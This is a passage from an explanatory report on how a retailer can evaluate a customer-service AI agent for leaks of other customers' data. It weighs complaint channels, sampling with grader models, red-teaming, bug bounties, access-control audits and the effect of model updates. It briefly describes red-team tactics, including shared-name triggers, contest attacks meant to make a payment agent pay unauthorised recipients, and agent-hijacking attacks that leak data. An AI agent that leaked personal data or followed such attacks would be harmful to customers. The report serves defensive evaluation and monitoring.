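The retailer can narrow down the methods in four steps.

1. Decide whether the question is about possibility, frequency, cause or compliance. Red-teaming can show that a leak is possible, and monitoring can show how often it happens. Finding the cause takes logs and people who know the system. An audit checks compliance with a rule, such as "the agent can open only the current customer's records".
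2. Rule out any method that can't deliver before the decision. If the launch is three weeks away, there is time for a red team and for an audit of one control, but monitoring can't begin until customers use the agent.
3. Settle what data the evaluator may see. Without access to real conversations, nobody can measure how often the agent leaks in use. An evaluator can still test it on invented customers and check its permissions.
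4. Decide who has to believe the result. The retailer's managers may accept a test by their own staff. A regulator, or customers whose addresses have leaked, will probably want an outsider who controls the conclusions and can publish them.

If no method passes all four steps, the retailer can change the decision instead. For example, it could launch to a tenth of its customers and take nine days rather than one to collect 30,000 conversations. The agent would leak about three times in that many conversations at either speed, but a slower launch gives staff time to stop it after the first leak.

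### Relying on complaints

If 1 per cent of the customers who see a leak report it, the retailer will get about one report a month, with a 37 per cent chance of getting none in any given month. The retailer would have to wait three months for a 95 per cent chance of at least one report, by which time the agent would have leaked about 300 times.

A reporting rate of 1 per cent is plausible. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google programmers who used an AI coding assistant and rated only 0.6 per cent of turns, spread over 2 per cent of conversations. A leaked address is more alarming than poor code, which should encourage people to report it. But the leak harms someone other than the customer who sees it, and that person doesn't know about it. Reports may also lack detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites earlier research in which users' comments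 were sparse, noisy and mostly limited to whether they accepted or rejected a reply.

One report can still be strong evidence if somebody checks it. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the leak rate is one in 10,000 or one in a million. If all reports are genuine, receiving exactly one in the first month is 37 times as probable at the higher rate. If customers also send a mistaken report every two months on average, it is only 1.1 times as probable, which is almost no evidence. An employee with the transcript and the customer's account could probably tell in a few minutes whether the leak was real.

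Reporting reduces privacy because the report contains another person's data. The report may also be kept longer than an ordinary conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) explains that when users of Claude rate a reply, Anthropic also receives the earlier part of the conversation and keeps it for longer than usual.

### Sampling real conversations

Once the agent is live, the retailer can grade 30,000 conversations, about a day's traffic. If it finds no leaks and the grader misses none, the rule of three puts the leak rate below about one in 10,000. This bound still allows for nearly 100 leaks a month. Lowering the bound to ten leaks a month would take 300,000 conversations without a leak, or nine days' traffic. If the grader catches only 80 per cent of leaks, even the one-in-10,000 bound takes 37,500 conversations.

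The computing needed for grading is cheap. According to *Insights Generator* (2026), Anthropic's list price for Claude Haiku 4.5 is $1 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $5 per million written. Claude Opus 4.6 costs five times as much. If the grader reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 per conversation, grading 30,000 conversations costs $75 with Haiku and $375 with Opus. Grading a month's traffic with Haiku costs $2,500.

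How often the grader checks also affects the price. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates a monitor's cost from the tokens it reads and writes at each check. A grader that runs once at the end reads the conversation once. To stop a leak before the conversation continues, the retailer would have to check after every message. A grader that reread everything each time would read 5.5 times as much text over ten messages of equal length.

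People's time is likely to cost more than the computing. A grader that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 sends human readers about 30 conversations with no leak from the daily sample, along with about three real leaks. Reading them at five minutes each takes just under three hours. If the retailer graded all million conversations, its staff would have to read about 1,100 a month, taking more than 90 hours. They would also see the private affairs of about 1,000 customers whose conversations contained no leak.

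Privacy is harder to protect here than with other faults, because the names and addresses that are usually removed first are the evidence. Replacing each person's details with a consistent code would hide identities while still showing that two customers appear in one conversation. The grader also needs to know which details belong to the current customer. Ordinary software could check the order numbers and email addresses in every reply against the customer's account and show staff only the mismatches, but it would miss a leak such as "your neighbour ordered the same sofa".

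Grouping conversations by topic would be a poor substitute. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Oracle that sorted 90,048 support chats by customers' concerns. The system creates a new topic only after it has collected at least ten similar concerns that don't fit an existing one. The retailer would reach ten in three days if every customer who saw a leak mentioned it in the chat, but it would take ten months if one in 100 did.

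### Red-teaming before launch

A red team can look for the leak in a copy of the agent filled with invented customers, so no real person's data is at risk. Suppose the agent sometimes confuses customers who have the same name. Shared names come up in one conversation in 2,000, and the agent leaks data in 20 per cent of those, which gives the overall rate of one in 10,000. A tester who thinks of trying shared names needs only 14 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a leak, while one who sends ordinary questions needs about 30,000.

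This discovery would also change the monitoring plan. The retailer could fix the fault before launch, then check the roughly 500 conversations a month in which two customers share a name. That would expose far fewer people than grading 30,000 conversations every day. A smaller random sample would still be worthwhile, because the red team may not have thought of every situation that causes leaks.

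Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025), a price list on a British government marketplace, lists AI red-teaming at £1,000 to £1,350 a day. Another supplier's rate card, *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day. At these rates, ten days' work would cost £10,000 to £16,000 before any tax and expenses. In the exercises that *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed, organisers gave human red-teamers between 30 minutes and two weeks.

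Public contests can attract many more testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran for 30 days, covered 22 models and offered $171,800 in prizes. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes another in which 457 people enrolled to test three models. *APort Vault* (2026) reports on a smaller contest, with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to make an AI payment agent send money to recipients its policy didn't allow. It ran from March to August and drew 4,371 usable attacks, 97.7 per cent of them in the first week. A retailer with a launch date would probably lose little by closing a similar contest after a fortnight. The drop in attacks after the first week isn't evidence that the agent was secure, since people may have lost interest.

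A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they find, suits this fault less well. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety flaws that covers attacks that hijack a user's agent and make it leak data, provided they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The retailer's agent leaks only one time in five even when two customers share a name, so under a similar rule a tester would have to find a more reliable trigger. OpenAI directs reports about access beyond a user's permissions to its separate security bounty, which pays up to $100,000 according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

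Bounties for serious misuse pay well but may be private. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 for a general way around its biological safeguards. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that Anthropic's equivalent, which pays up to $35,000, accepts people only by application or invitation and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programs pay only for successes, so the sums don't show how much work unsuccessful searchers did.

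### Auditing the access controls

The retailer could also ask why the agent can see other customers' records. Access controls, the rules for which records a person or program may open, could prevent this. If the agent's login opens the whole customer database, only the model's behaviour prevents a leak. A separate program could instead give the agent only the current customer's records, so that it has no others to reveal.

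An auditor can test the database's access controls without talking to the agent. She logs in as an invented customer and asks the database for another customer's order, using the same kind of request the agent would send. The database doesn't choose its answers at random as a language model does, so she can learn more from a few dozen well-chosen requests than from thousands of chats. An instruction telling the model never to reveal other people's data doesn't count as an access control, because the model may fail to follow it.

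Razorthorn charges £950 to £1,250 a day to assess security controls, and the other supplier charges £1,300 a day for technical security auditing. Five days would cost about £5,000 to £6,500. The retailer can commission this work without the model developer's permission. It is a much smaller job than the company audits that Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost at least $300,000.

Suppliers don't appear to advertise prices for embedded evaluation, sorting users' reports or independent monitoring of a deployed agent. The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that third-party assessment can't reach the necessary depth and scale without clear economic models, but its report contains no prices.

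It makes sense to do the audit first. If the control is missing, the retailer should install it before paying anyone to measure how often the agent leaks. If the control works, the red team can concentrate on the remaining risks, such as accounts that two people share or notes that an employee saved under the wrong name. The retailer might then grade 30,000 conversations each week after launch, instead of each day.

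The payment contest provides some support for this approach, because its agent also worked behind a separate authorisation layer. At the hardest level, none of 853 attacks produced a forbidden payment. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.35 per cent per attack (own arithmetic), though the attacks weren't independent and a more skilled attacker might have succeeded.

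### Acting on early evidence

A weak result that arrives in time can be more useful than a strong one. Suppose the retailer skipped all these checks and the agent is already live. The retailer's managers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent leaks at a rate of one in 10,000, and that otherwise it doesn't leak. A quick test takes a week, detects the fault 60 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. A thorough audit takes two months and makes no mistakes.

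If the fault exists and the retailer waits for the audit, the agent will leak about 200 times. Running the quick test first and keeping the audit as a backup lowers the average to 94, even though the test often misses the fault. Only 72 per cent of alarms would be correct, but switching off order look-ups after an alarm would still be worthwhile as long as a needless shutdown did less harm than about 450 leaks.

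The case for acting early is weaker when an action is hard to reverse. The retailer can turn look-ups back on in a minute, but it can't easily withdraw a public accusation against the developer or revive a cancelled contract. The case is also weaker when the initial probability of a leak is low. If managers had thought a leak only 2 per cent likely, an alarm would raise that to only 11 per cent, and they might reasonably wait. If they would keep the agent running whatever the quick test found, they shouldn't pay for the test.

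Strong evidence can also come too late to inform the decision it concerns. Adan and colleagues found no record that any of five African benchmarking projects had access to commercial models before release, so the projects' results came after the developers had decided to launch. Faster computers wouldn't have solved this, since one of the studies needed only about 20 hours of processor time.

### When a second evaluator adds little

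Suppose half of all such agents have a fault, and an evaluator passes a faulty agent 20 per cent of the time and always passes a sound one. One pass lowers the probability of a fault from 50 to 17 per cent. A second pass from an evaluator whose errors are independent lowers it to 4 per cent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, two passes lower it only to 11 per cent. If both evaluators always miss the same faults, it stays at 17 per cent after the second pass.

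Evaluators share errors when they use the same grading model, read the same selection of transcripts or work under the same limits on access. In the joint test of AI agents that Singapore and the United Kingdom led in 2025, the automated grader was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Another institute using the same grader would not have corrected the grader's mistakes in those languages. Brundage and colleagues want several teams with "no shared dependencies" at their highest level of assurance. The Frontier Model Forum says that agreement between independent parties strengthens confidence when they use different methods.

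The Forum also suggests giving testers a list of known flaws, which saves money because they don't spend time finding them again. But sharing the list removes one way to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds ten flaws in the retailer's agent, another finds eight, and six appear on both lists. Together they have found 12 flaws. If the teams searched independently and all flaws were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be about 13. A large overlap could also mean that both teams looked in the same places, so the true number may be higher. To check for this, the retailer could hide a few flaws of different kinds in the test copy. It should give the second team the list only after that team has done its own search.

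For this fault, a good reporting channel would probably add more than a second grading model. Two models may both miss an address because neither has information about whose it is, but a customer will notice at once that it isn't hers.

### What an update resets

Suppose the developer replaces the model behind the agent once a month. After each replacement, the retailer's count of clean conversations describes a model that no longer answers its customers. The old count is still some evidence, since many updates won't affect leaks. But if there is a one in five chance that an update has changed how the agent handles personal data, even a very large count from before the update doesn't reduce that chance.

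Other evidence remains useful after the model changes. Staff can rerun the red team's successful attacks on the new model in an hour or so, although this won't reveal new ways to cause a leak. They should also check the grader on known leaks, because the new model may word leaks differently. The access controls don't depend on the model, so the audit of them remains valid as long as the controls, the agent's login and its tools stay the same.

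The retailer needs to know when an update is coming. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about important changes in advance, and the retailer could ask for the same notice in its contract. It should also pay for retests when it buys the original test. All 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues studied relied on temporary resources, such as grants or free computing credits. Relying on temporary resources makes it hard for evaluators to follow a model from one version to the next.

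Frequent updates also limit what monitoring can establish. If the retailer graded all million conversations between two updates and found no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate would still be three in a million. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three months, and by then the developer would have replaced the model twice. To rule out rarer leaks, the retailer has to rely on evidence that still applies after an update, such as the audit of its access controls.
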